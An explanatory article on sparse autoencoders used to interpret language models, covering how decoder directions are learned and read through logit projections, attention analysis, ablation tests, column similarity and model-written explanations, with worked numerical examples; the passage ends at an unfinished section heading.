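# Sparse autoencoder decoder directions: how they are interpreted and how they combine

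## How a sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of directions

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal states of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each internal state as a sum of a few vectors from a learned list, called its dictionary, which may hold thousands or millions of entries. These vectors are the SAE's decoder directions. Researchers study them because many seem to correspond to something a person can name, such as Chinese text, a literary style or a refusal to answer. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain what a neural network does by finding the variables it computes on the way to its output.

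### Inside a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. For each token in the text, the model keeps a vector, which is a list of numbers, and updates it at each layer. Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google that is often used in SAE research, has 26 layers and vectors of 2,304 numbers.

In a transformer, the design that nearly all current language models share, each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) then transforms each token's vector separately, by way of a row of simple units, its neurons. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there, and Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives the schematic form:

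new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

The running total for one token is called the residual stream. Because layers add to it, a direction that one layer writes stays available to every later layer unless something cancels it. After the last layer, a large matrix called the unembedding turns the residual stream into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more likely the model is to produce that token next.

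An activation vector is the list of numbers a model computes at one layer for one token. Most SAEs use activation vectors from the residual stream, though researchers also train them on the separate outputs of attention and the MLP.

### More meanings than dimensions

The individual numbers in an activation vector, such as neuron activations, often have no single clear meaning. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

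An alternative to studying single neurons is to study directions in activation space. A direction can be any weighted mixture of the neurons' activations, so a single neuron is a special case. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a model represents each feature of its input as a direction, and several features present at once as the sum of their directions, each scaled by how strongly the feature is present. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the classic example of word vectors, where subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to "queen". The hypothesis requires only the step from features to activation vector to be linear, so the model may use nonlinear computation to detect the features in a text.

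A space of 2,304 dimensions can hold at most 2,304 directions at right angles to one another, and a language model presumably represents far more than 2,304 features. Superposition is the hypothesis that it represents them with directions that overlap slightly. This overlap causes interference when we measure the strength of feature i by taking the dot product of the activation vector with direction i. The result is the true value plus a contribution from every other active feature, in proportion to the overlap between its direction and direction i.

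A small example shows how features that share dimensions interfere with each other, and why sparsity makes this tolerable. Five directions of length 1 are spaced evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart, so that five features share two dimensions. When one feature is active at strength 1, the reading along its own direction is 1, the readings along the two neighbouring directions are 0.31, and the remaining two are −0.81. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and setting any negative result to zero removes the false readings, but lowers the true one to 0.69. This procedure fails when the two neighbours of a third feature are both active at strength 1. Their sum is 0.62 times the third direction, so the third feature gets a weak positive reading and the two active features get zero. The scheme works as long as features rarely coincide.

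Elhage and colleagues trained networks of this kind on synthetic features, each of which was zero with a set probability. With five features, two dimensions and dense data, the network gave perpendicular directions to the two most important features and dropped the other three. When the features were sparse, it stored more of them, but they interfered with one another. A purely linear network never stored extra features, because it had no step that sets small or negative readings to zero. These results establish superposition in toy models with features designed by the experimenters, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much carries over to real networks. It is also still disputed whether superposition causes neurons in language models to have several meanings; *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) calls it "a hypothesised cause".

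If both hypotheses hold, an activation vector is a sum of a few directions from a very large, unknown set. An SAE is an attempt to learn that set from examples.

A feature is a property that the language model itself represents, while a latent is one unit of a trained SAE. A latent may match a feature, part of one, a mixture of several, or none. Earlier papers used "feature" for both, as Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) note in *Gemma Scope*. Many papers still do, so a report of "millions of features" is normally a count of latents.

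### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

Let x be an activation vector with n numbers, and let the SAE have M latents, where M is much larger than n. The SAE consists of two equations:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

First, the encoder takes the dot product of x with each row of the matrix W_enc, where row i is the encoder vector of latent i. It then adds a bias to each result and applies the activation rule σ, which sets nearly all of them to zero. The output f is a list of M latent activations, none of them negative.

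The second equation is the decoder. Column i of W_dec is the decoder direction of latent i, written d_i. Multiplying a matrix by a list of numbers means adding up its columns, each scaled by the matching number, so the decoder equation is the same thing as

x̂ = b_dec + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + … + f_M d_M

The reconstruction x̂ is a fixed bias vector plus the sum of each latent's decoder direction multiplied by its activation. Latents with zero activation add nothing, so if 50 latents are active on a token, the sum has 50 nonzero terms. The reconstruction error is the difference between x and x̂. Some papers and code, including *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), put the activations to the left of the decoder matrix when multiplying. The decoder directions are then the rows of the stored matrix instead of its columns, but the reconstruction is the same.

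Three activation rules are common. ReLU sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. TopK keeps the K largest values and sets the others to zero. JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves larger ones unchanged. Each latent has its own learned threshold.

Training adjusts the encoder, the decoder and the biases together, over billions of activation vectors, to make a loss as small as possible. In the SAEs of Bricken and colleagues the loss is

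(squared length of x − x̂) + λ (f_1 + f_2 + … + f_M)

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the latent activations, and the experimenter sets its weight λ. Without pressure towards sparsity, a dictionary with more columns than dimensions could reconstruct x in infinitely many ways, and there would be no reason to expect individual columns to mean anything.

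The L1 penalty also shrinks latent activations. Suppose one latent should reconstruct a vector of length 2 along its direction. If its activation is f and the penalty coefficient is λ, the loss is (2 − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = 2 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the activation is 1.9 instead of 2. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, give this shrinkage as one reason to prefer TopK, which fixes the number of active latents and needs no penalty. JumpReLU SAEs such as those of Lieberum and colleagues penalise the count of active latents, whose average over many tokens is the L0. This count does not change smoothly, so training the thresholds requires an approximate gradient.

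These objectives don't take into account what the language model later does with x, and the training data have no labels. Bricken and colleagues consider it an advantage that the objectives ignore the model's output, because a direction's effect on that output can then serve as an independent check on the direction. There are exceptions. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained a few finished SAEs further to preserve the model's predictions as well as its activations.

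### What the training fixes and what it leaves open

Each decoder direction in these dictionaries usually has length 1. Without this constraint, doubling a column's length and halving its latent's activation would lower an L1 penalty but leave the reconstruction unchanged. Repeating this would bring the penalty close to zero without making the activations any sparser. Lieberum and colleagues rescale all columns to length 1 after every training step. Their penalty is the number of active latents, which rescaling cannot lower, so they use unit length only as a convention. It is convenient because a latent activation of 3 then means that the latent adds a vector of length 3.

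The order of the columns is also arbitrary. Reordering them, along with their encoder vectors and biases, gives the same SAE. Latent 6159 in one SAE for a Qwen model is active on Chinese text, but the number carries no information about what that latent or latents 6158 and 6160 respond to. The sign of a direction does matter, because latent activations cannot be negative. A latent can only add a positive multiple of d_i to the reconstruction, so an SAE needs a second latent to add a negative multiple.

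The encoder vector determines which activation vectors switch a latent on, and the decoder direction is what the latent adds to the reconstruction once it is on. Lieberum and colleagues set the two equal at the start of training and then let them diverge. They differ because directions overlap, and a two-dimensional example is enough to show why overlap has this effect.

### A dictionary with three entries

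Take the columns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), all of length 1, and ignore the biases. The activation vector to rebuild is (1.2, 1.6). Two exact reconstructions suggest themselves:

| Reconstruction | Active latents | Total activation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 2 |
| 1.2 × (1, 0) + 1.6 × (0, 1) | 2 | 2.8 |

Both options reconstruct the input with zero error, so the sparsity term determines which is preferred, and every version of it favours using the third column alone. The L1 penalty is 2λ for the third column and 2.8λ for the two-latent alternative. A penalty on the number of active latents is λ for the third column and 2λ for the alternative. TopK with K = 1 allows only one active latent, which rules out the alternative.

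Suppose instead that the first and second columns stand for different features, and both happened to occur on this token, at strengths 1.2 and 1.6. The activation vector is still (1.2, 1.6), and training still favors the sparser account. Zhao states that, in general, if two features always occur together in the data, no training objective based on reconstruction can reliably separate them without further assumptions.

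Data in which features occur in varying proportions helps identify the true features, but less than one might expect. Suppose the true features are (1, 0) and (0, 1). They reconstruct the vector (1.2, 0.8) with a total activation of 2. But 1 × (0.6, 0.8) plus 0.6 × (1, 0) also reconstructs it exactly, with a total of only 1.6. Both reconstructions use two latents, so counting active latents doesn't distinguish them, while an L1 penalty still favours the one that uses the mixture (0.6, 0.8).

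Whether training would create the mixed column depends on how common the combination is and how many spare columns the SAE has. In the extreme case that Gao and colleagues describe, an SAE with unlimited latents, only one of which may be active at a time, could place a column in every direction and reconstruct everything perfectly. It would be useless because its dictionary would only be a list of all the activation vectors. Good reconstruction at high sparsity is therefore weak evidence that the columns are the model's own features.

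The same three columns show why the encoder needs vectors of its own. If each encoder vector equals its decoder direction and the rule is ReLU, the dot products of (1.2, 1.6) with the three columns are 1.2, 1.6 and 2. All three latents are therefore active, and the decoder returns (2.4, 3.2), twice the correct output. TopK with K = 1 fixes this by keeping only the 2. A different encoder vector can also help. If the first latent's encoder vector is (1, −0.75), its dot product with (1, 0) is still 1, but its dot product with (0.6, 0.8) is 0. The latent no longer responds to the third direction, and its decoder direction is still (1, 0). In a real SAE, with thousands of overlapping columns, a latent's encoder vector reflects both what the latent represents and what it must be distinguished from.

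Finding the sparsest combination of given columns that exactly reproduces a vector is a hard problem in general. An SAE makes one quick pass with a matrix and a threshold, and sometimes gets the combination wrong. Bricken and colleagues chose it over stronger methods partly because those methods might find features that the language model, which cannot run such a search, could never read from its own activations.

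### From images to language models

In the 1990s, the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field learned sparse codes for natural images, representing each image as a sum of a few elements from an overcomplete set. They asked whether the visual cortex works in a similar way. The TopK rule comes from the k-sparse autoencoder, which Makhzani and Frey published in 2013.

Interpretability researchers turned to sparse autoencoders (SAEs) after disappointing results with single neurons. Shu and colleagues date the single-neuron work at OpenAI and Anthropic to 2022 and 2023, and the move to SAEs on small language models to late 2023. At Anthropic, Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. Cunningham and colleagues had independently arrived at the same method.

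Dictionaries then grew quickly. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained one with 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI report that only 12 million of these were alive. The rest were dead, meaning that they never activated in 10 million tokens. In their own SAEs, Gao and colleagues found up to 90% dead latents when they took no countermeasures. They reduced the share to 7% in their largest dictionary, which has 16 million latents and was trained on GPT-4, by starting the encoder as a copy of the decoder and adding a loss term that trains dead latents to predict the remaining reconstruction error.

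Claude and GPT-4 are closed models, so outsiders could do little with either result. In August 2024, Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a set of more than 400 SAEs for the open Gemma 2 models, with over 30 million latents in total. Training them took more than a fifth of the computation used to train GPT-3, which helps explain why most researchers now use dictionaries that someone else has trained.

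### The public suites in 2026

Gemma Scope has two large successors. Google DeepMind (2025) announced Gemma Scope 2, for the Gemma 3 models, in December 2025, and Qwen's developers followed with *Qwen-Scope* (2026) in May 2026.

| Suite | Language models | Activation rule | Latents per SAE | Described in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2: 2B and 9B, some layers of 27B | JumpReLU | 16 thousand to 1 million | Lieberum and colleagues |
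| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3: 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B | JumpReLU | 16 thousand to 1 million | McDougall and colleagues |
| Qwen-Scope | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | TopK, with K = 50 or 100 | 32 thousand to 128 thousand | *Qwen-Scope* |

Llama Scope covers Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes another suite, for three Qwen3 models trained to follow instructions. In June 2026, He, Wang and colleagues promised to release the weights in the coming months. Gemma Scope 2 also includes transcoders, which predict a layer's output from its input, whereas an SAE reconstructs its own input.

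Researchers still use older SAE suites alongside newer ones. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (June 2026) used Gemma Scope 2 and Llama Scope because these are the suites practitioners use. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (October 2026) took its reference SAEs from the original Gemma Scope, at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the Google DeepMind team that released both Gemma suites says it has given lower priority to fundamental research on tools like SAEs.

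## What the weights say about a direction

An SAE's latents have no labels after training, so researchers usually work out what one stands for by collecting the texts that activate it most strongly and looking for a pattern. They can also start from the weights, which requires no text. A decoder direction has as many entries as the residual stream, and each part of the language model gets its input by multiplying the residual stream by a matrix. Multiplying the direction by the same matrix gives what that part would receive from the latent. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) does this for SAEs at every layer of Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

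### The next tokens a direction promotes

The logit of a token is the dot product of the final residual stream with that token's column in the unembedding. Since the residual stream is a sum, each vector in the sum contributes separately to every logit. Latent i contributes its activation f_i times the dot product of d_i with the token's column. Ranking the vocabulary by this dot product puts the tokens the direction promotes at the top and those it suppresses at the bottom. This ranking is the logit projection, an application of the logit lens.

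Suppose the residual stream has three dimensions, the vocabulary has four tokens, and d_i is (0.6, 0.8, 0).

| Token | Unembedding column | Dot product with d_i | Change in logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ice | (1, 2, 0) | 2.2 | +1.1 |
| cold | (2, 1, 0) | 2.0 | +1.0 |
| the | (0, 0, 3) | 0 | 0 |
| hot | (−2, 1, 0) | −0.4 | −0.2 |

The last column assumes that the latent's activation is 5 and that the model divides the residual stream by 10 before the unembedding. The model turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and rescaling the results to sum to 1, so only differences between logits affect the probabilities. The latent raises the logit for "ice" by 1.3 relative to the logit for "hot", which multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by e^1.3, or about 3.7. A person reading this list would probably label the latent "cold".

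The division by 10 represents normalisation. Before the unembedding, Gemma and Llama models divide the residual stream by its root-mean-square size and scale each coordinate by a learned weight. The divisor depends on everything else in the residual stream, so the weights alone determine how the tokens rank, but not how large the effect is in a particular text.

The projection also covers only the direct route from the latent to the output. In Gemma 2 9B, the output of a latent at layer 5 is part of the input to 36 later layers, and the projection leaves out what they do with it. Those layers may use a direction even if its token list makes no sense.

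### The tokens that switch a latent on

The residual stream at each position starts as the token's embedding vector. The dot product of a latent's encoder vector with this embedding measures how strongly the token by itself pushes the latent towards activation. This measure is most useful in early layers, before attention and the MLPs have added much to the residual stream.

Gemma 2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding (tied embeddings), so the two projections would carry the same information if a latent's encoder vector and decoder direction were identical. Cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by both their lengths, measures how close they are. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. In the SAEs for Gemma 2 9B, Liu and Deng found an average of about 0.8 between a latent's two vectors, falling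 to about 0.55 in early layers. The Llama SAEs had much lower values throughout.

Overlap between columns is a likely reason for the gap, as in the earlier three-column example. For SAEs trained on text embeddings, *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports an average of 0.57, with lower values for latents with a close neighbour in the dictionary.

### What a direction does to attention

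An attention layer consists of several heads. Each head multiplies the residual stream at every token by one matrix to get a query and by another to get a key. It then computes a score for each pair of a token and an earlier token by taking the dot product of the token's query with the earlier token's key and dividing by the square root of the number of entries in each. The higher the score, the more information the head takes from the earlier token.

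Multiplying d_i by the next layer's query matrix gives q_i, the shift that latent i makes to the query of the token where it is active. Multiplying d_j by the key matrix gives k_j, the shift that latent j makes to a key. Their scaled dot product is

s_ij = (q_i · k_j) / √(entries per query)

and it measures how strongly a token with latent i active attends to an earlier token with latent j active. If s_ij is 0.5 and the two activations are 4 and 3, the pair adds 4 × 3 × 0.5 = 6 to the score. The head's full score is the sum of these terms over all pairs of active latents, plus terms for the decoder bias.

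Liu and Deng's derivation leaves out normalisation, the reconstruction error, and the rotation by token position that both model families apply to queries and keys. They checked the effect of normalisation at eight layers of Gemma 2 9B, and latents ranked almost the same with and without it (average rank correlations between 0.88 and 0.99).

To find latents with a special role in attention, Liu and Deng simulated how each latent, acting as a query, divides its attention among all the latents in the dictionary. They call a latent a query specialist if, in at least one head, ten keys together receive more than 95% of its attention. They call a latent a key hub if the ten queries that attend to it most give it, on average, more than 25% of their attention.

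| Share of latents | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query specialists | 39.54% | 53.82% | 9.75% |
| Key hubs | 2.90% | 6.15% | 0.85% |

The simulation is a much stricter test than a real text, where only the active latents compete. It is also stricter for Llama than for Gemma 2 9B, because Llama's SAEs have 32,768 latents and Gemma's have 16,384. Liu and Deng suggest this is one reason Llama's figures are low. Lowering the first cutoff from 95% to 25% nearly triples Llama's share of query specialists, to 28.83%.

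In both Gemma models, the number of specialists rises and falls with a period of two layers. Gemma 2's layers alternate with the same period between attending to a local window and attending to the whole text. Llama has no such alternation, and Liu and Deng found no such oscillation in its SAEs. The dictionaries evidently reflect something about how the model is built, even though the SAEs were trained only to reconstruct activations.

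### How many latents have a readable token list

Some logit projections are easy to read. At layer 27 of Gemma 2 9B, one latent promotes "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled", and another promotes "your" and its equivalents in several languages. To count such latents, Liu and Deng chose three metrics from 23 candidates:

- Levenshtein similarity compares the spelling of the ten most promoted tokens, two at a time. It is 1 minus the number of single-character edits that turn one token into the other, divided by the length of the longer token. For "trust" and "distrust" it is 1 − 3/8, or 0.625.
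- Cosine similarity compares the embeddings of the same ten tokens, so it can recognise synonyms and translations that look nothing alike.
- Top-100 entropy measures how evenly the effect spreads over the 100 most promoted tokens. It is 0 if one token gets everything and ln 100, about 4.605, if all get the same.

A latent counts as semantic if its spelling and embedding similarities are high enough and its entropy is low enough. None of these metrics has a natural gap between good and bad lists, so Liu and Deng set each cutoff at the metric's median in one layer, about two thirds of the way through the model, and used the same cutoffs at every other layer. On average across layers, 24.01% of latents counted as semantic in Gemma 2 2B and 25.62% in Gemma 2 9B.

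These figures depend heavily on the choice of the median:

| Percentile that sets the cutoffs | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25th (lenient) | 50.4% | 50.5% | 33.4% |
| 50th (Liu and Deng's choice) | 24.0% | 25.6% | 20.8% |
| 75th (strict) | 9.9% | 10.0% | 6.9% |

At the layer that supplies the medians, at most half of the latents can pass, whatever the SAE has learned. If the three metrics were statistically independent, 12.5% would pass. A result near a quarter mostly reflects the rule and how much the metrics agree, so it would be a mistake to quote it as the share of latents that have a token-level meaning.

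The differences between layers depend less on the cutoff, because the layers keep nearly the same ranking at any cutoff from the 25th percentile to the 75th. In the Gemma models, the pass rate is high in the first layers, falls in the middle and rises again towards the end. In Llama, it starts near zero and rises to over 50% at the last layer. Llama's encoder projection shows the opposite pattern, with pass rates that are very high in the first layers and close to zero after the first third of the model.

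Liu and Deng attribute the contrast to Llama's separate matrices for embedding and unembedding. In Llama, early latents recognise input tokens and can be read only through the embedding matrix, while late latents predict output tokens and can be read only through the unembedding matrix. Gemma uses the same matrix for both, so a direction that represents the current token also gives a coherent list of tokens under the logit projection. The high pass rate in Gemma's early layers may therefore have little to do with prediction. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence comes from only two Gemma models and one Llama model, and their SAEs come from different teams with different training methods.

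The entropy cutoffs on the encoder side are also a problem. They lie between 4.598 and 4.605, practically the maximum, so a latent can pass with an almost perfectly even spread across tokens. The entropy test therefore doesn't pick out latents tied to a few decisive tokens.

Liu and Deng also gave Llama-3-70B-Instruct the five most promoted tokens of each sampled latent and asked whether the tokens expressed one coherent meaning. Its answers agreed well with the metrics (an average Cohen's kappa of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). But the sample contained only latents that passed all three tests or failed all three, which left out the doubtful cases where a judge would be most useful.

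In the Gemma models, latents with readable lists tend to be less involved in attention than other latents, although the two groups overlap a lot. In Llama's early layers, latents with readable lists tend to be more involved.

### Checking the predictions by ablation

Liu and Deng tested whether token lists correctly describe what latents do by removing latents from a running model. They sampled up to 100 semantic latents at each of 16 layers, eight in Gemma 2 9B and eight in Llama. For each latent, they took its most strongly activating text from Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing SAE latents, and cut the text off at the token where the activation peaks. They then set the activation to zero and recorded the change in the logit of the token that the latent promotes most. As a control, they used a latent that had failed all three metrics, was active at the same token and had a decoder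 direction of nearly the same length.

The semantic latent changed the logit more than its control in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer. Its median effect ranged from 0.8 to 7.1, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the controls.

The comparison favors the semantic latents more than it appears to. The measured token comes from the semantic latent's own list, and there is no reason to expect the control to affect it. The text is also the one on which the semantic latent is most active, while the control only has to be active. Ablation removes f_i d_i, so the vectors removed for two latents can differ greatly in size even if their decoder directions are equally long. In Gemma Scope every decoder column has length 1, so matching on length has no effect there.

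The experiment supports the narrower claim that a latent with a readable list promotes the top token on that list, even at layer 5 of Gemma 2 9B, where the median change was 1.4. It is less clear whether semantic latents matter more to the output in general. Removing them changed the whole next-token distribution far more than removing the controls did, but the difference in activation could account for part of that too.

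The attention roles passed a similar test, with the same weakness in the controls. Removing a query specialist changed the predicted head's attention pattern more than removing its control did in 93% to 100% of pairs. For key hubs, the range was 88% to 98%. Removing a hub typically changed the share of attention that later tokens gave to its position by only about 0.001 on average.

This kind of ablation can't test the encoder projection, because setting a latent's activation to zero removes its output without showing which tokens activated it.

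### Columns that point in similar directions

Researchers also compare columns with each other, usually by cosine similarity. In 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about ±0.02 (1/√2,304), so 0.3 is much larger than expected by chance.

Latents with similar decoder columns often have related meanings. *Llama Scope* (2024) starts from a latent at layer 15 that is active on historical events harmful to humanity and collects the latents with the most similar columns from three SAEs for that layer. GPT-4o described the texts that activate them, and all 36 latents in the group concerned wars, pandemics, natural disasters and similar events. This is one hand-picked group, and *Llama Scope* warns that cosine similarity is not a direct measure of similarity in meaning. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, uses the resemblance to test written explanations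 of latents, by checking whether an explanation can be used to distinguish texts that activate the latent from texts that activate its nearest neighbours.

Some groups of columns form recognisable shapes. Engels and colleagues clustered dictionary columns and found circles for the days of the week and the months (cited in Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *Sparsification and Reconstruction from the Perspective of Representation Geometry*). *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searches for such groups systematically by sorting columns into clusters that each span only a few dimensions, since latents that write into the same small subspace may jointly encode one variable.

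In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) treat near-identical decoder columns as redundant because an ideal dictionary would have one latent for each concept. Across hundreds of SAEs, they found more redundancy among the latents that account for the largest share of total activation, and those latents were also harder to interpret. A cosine near 1 is consistent with either duplicate latents or latents that cover adjacent ranges of one continuous variable.

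*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) measured the similarity of each decoder column to its nearest neighbour in the Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The similarities were well above those of random directions, but few were extremely high. In some of the SAEs, between 10 and 100 latents had a nearest neighbour with similarity above 0.97.

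Two latents can have different functions even when their decoder columns have a cosine similarity of 0.97. If both columns have length 1, they differ by a vector of length √(2 − 2 × 0.97), or about 0.24. When both latents have an activation of 10, the difference is about 2.4, and a later layer that is sensitive to the direction of that difference can respond differently to each latent.

Decoder similarity also leaves out the encoder, which determines when a latent is active. When *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) matched latents between two SAEs, most pairs with similar decoder directions also had similar encoder vectors. For a smaller group, the closest match by decoder and the closest match by encoder were different latents.

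*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) gives an extreme example from a small artificial model with known features. In a well-trained SAE, 22 features each had a decoder column that matched them with a cosine of at least 0.90, but for two of them the matching latent was never active when the feature occurred. In a poorly trained SAE, this happened for 17 of 22, including matches with a cosine of almost exactly 1.

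Much of the problem in the well-trained SAE comes from ignoring sign. The model had stored some pairs of features as opposite directions on one line. Bal's measure ignores sign, as he says is typical, so it counts a single column as a match for both features, although the column's latent can be active for only one of them. Keeping the sign avoids this particular error. Bal also tried 83 concepts on a published SAE for GPT-2 small. Only seven had a matching column, and one of those matches was inert, but seven matches are too few to estimate how often matches are inert.

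### Putting a column into words

A person still has to interpret the token lists, and for many columns the list has no clear meaning. A newer approach adds the column to a language model's internal state and has the model describe it.

Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to explain a latent from its decoder direction. The prompt is the same for every latent. At a chosen layer, the program rescales the direction to a fifth of the typical length of the activation vectors there and adds it to several tokens of the prompt. The layers up to that point stay frozen, so the activation space that the direction came from does not change. Training adjusts the later layers so that the model's answer matches an existing explanation of the latent. The explanations come from Neuronpedia, where language models wrote them from texts that activate the latent. Meng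 and colleagues kept only those that another language model rated as specific and well supported.

A language model judged whether the verbalizers' explanations of latents left out of training agreed with the Neuronpedia explanations. The first of the three test sets met the same quality standard as the training data, and the other two met a stricter one. Low-numbered latents formed a separate set because training for the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs prioritizes the first latents, so the order of the columns carries information in these dictionaries, unlike in most.

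| Model and layer | Training examples | Training standard | Strict standard | Strict standard, low numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, layer 16 | none | 1.6% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B, layer 16 | 48,000 | 52.3% | 56.1% | 80.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B, layer 53 | 24,000 | 26.7% | 24.5% | 51.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 9 | 24,000 | 37.6% | 39.4% | 56.0% |
| Gemma 3 1B, layer 22 | 48,000 | 5.5% | 6.7% | 10.0% |

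Without training, the 27B model almost never produces a matching explanation. After training on 1,500 examples, it reaches 36.4% agreement on the first test set. Agreement is generally lower for late layers, perhaps because fewer layers remain to process the added direction, although the latents also differ between layers because each layer has its own SAE.

The ability carries over to other dictionaries. The verbalizer for layer 16 reached 64.4% on an unseen, smaller SAE for the same layer. Meng and colleagues also used a learned linear map to move columns from the 1B and 4B models into the 27B model's space. This worked slightly better than a dedicated verbalizer for the 1B model, but worse than one for the 4B model.

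These percentages are harder to interpret. Meng and colleagues call explanations from activating texts superficial, yet they use them both to train the verbalizer and to grade it. High agreement shows that a decoder direction contains enough information to predict such an explanation, but it isn't evidence that the explanation is right, as Meng and colleagues acknowledge. The filtering also removed latents whose activating texts had no coherent pattern, so the results don't extend to a whole dictionary.

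The verbalizer may be more accurate than Neuronpedia in some of the cases where they disagree. Neuronpedia describes one latent as "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while the verbalizer outputs "forever", which is always the latent's most activated token. However, Meng and colleagues selected this example and ran each configuration only once.

Adding the columns of a latent for love and enthusiasm and a latent for coffee gave "love of coffee". Reversing a column changed "lessons learned" to "lesson plan", which is not really an opposite. Since latent activations are never negative, the SAE never uses the reversed direction, and it is unclear what a correct answer would be. Reversing the column of a second latent, labelled "lessons", also gave "lesson plan", although the cosine between the two columns is only 0.09. Latents with closely related explanations can evidently have columns that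 are nearly at right angles.

Another kind of verbalizer was never trained on SAE columns. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* describes two models. The first, the activation verbalizer, puts an activation vector into words, and the second tries to rebuild the vector from those words. How closely the rebuilt vector matches the original provides a training signal without human labels. In a Neuronpedia blog post also titled *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Lin and Chanin (2026) gave the first model decoder directions instead of activation vectors. They report "passable explanations for some SAE features", some of which matched the activating texts.

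They ran no formal test, call the exercise "super unscientific" and say they don't know why it sometimes works. The verbalizer may explain a single column poorly, because it learned from whole activation vectors, each the sum of many directions, and a single column is a very different input. These verbalizers can also produce fluent explanations that are wrong, and Lin and Chanin call for reliable benchmarks.

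As a check, Lin and Chanin ran the second model on a latent's existing label and compared the resulting vector with the decoder direction. The similarity was almost always very low. They suspect a conceptual error in the method; a decoder direction may first have to be moved closer to the model's ordinary activations. Comparing the wording of the verbalizer's explanation with that of the label worked better, but this only measures how similar the two descriptions are.

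## Which inputs activate a latent

Most published labels for latents, including those on Neuronpedia, are based on the text that activates those latents. To find this text, a researcher runs the language model over a large corpus of text, passes the activation vector at every token through the SAE's encoder, and records how active each latent is on each token. The researcher then picks a latent, lists the passages on which it was most active (its maximum-activating examples), and looks for something they have in common.

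The number of latents that activate depends on the corpus. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) ran 10 million tokens from the RedPajama collection through Gemma 2 9B and its 131,000-latent SAEs. On average, 15% of the latents in a layer never activated. With text from the Pile, which they considered closer to the SAEs' training data, the figure was 1%.

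A latent's strongest examples can also mislead. A latent might respond most strongly to legal contracts and at half strength to anything with numbered paragraphs, and its top twenty texts would all be contracts. Bricken and colleagues note that many neurons with several meanings appear to have a single meaning when researchers look only at the top examples. They therefore divided the range from zero to a latent's maximum activation into 11 equal intervals and sampled texts from each, which gives every strength the same weight however rare it is. Paulo and colleagues instead sorted the activating texts by strength and drew from ten groups of equal size, so their sample reflects how often each strength occurs.

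### Specificity and sensitivity

A researcher's guess about a latent's concept can be wrong because its specificity or its sensitivity is low. Specificity is the share of the latent's active tokens on which the concept is present. Sensitivity is the share of the concept's tokens on which the latent is active.

Suppose a latent seems to respond to names of diseases. A corpus of 100,000 tokens contains 200 such names, and the latent is active on 150 tokens.

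| Latent activation | Active tokens | Disease names among them | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 20 | 20 | 100% |
| Medium | 50 | 45 | 90% |
| Weak | 80 | 55 | 69% |
| All | 150 | 120 | 80% |

The sensitivity is 120/200, or 60%. Someone who reads only the 20 strongest examples sees 20 disease names and has no reason to doubt the label. Sampling the whole range of activations reveals the 30 false activations, but the 80 missed names are not in any list of activating texts, so a researcher needs another way to find instances of the concept to measure sensitivity.

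Statisticians call the 80% figure "precision" and use "specificity" for the share of tokens without the concept on which the latent stays inactive, here 99,770 out of 99,800, or 99.97%. For a rare concept, specificity is close to 100% even when the label is poor.

### The Arabic-script latent

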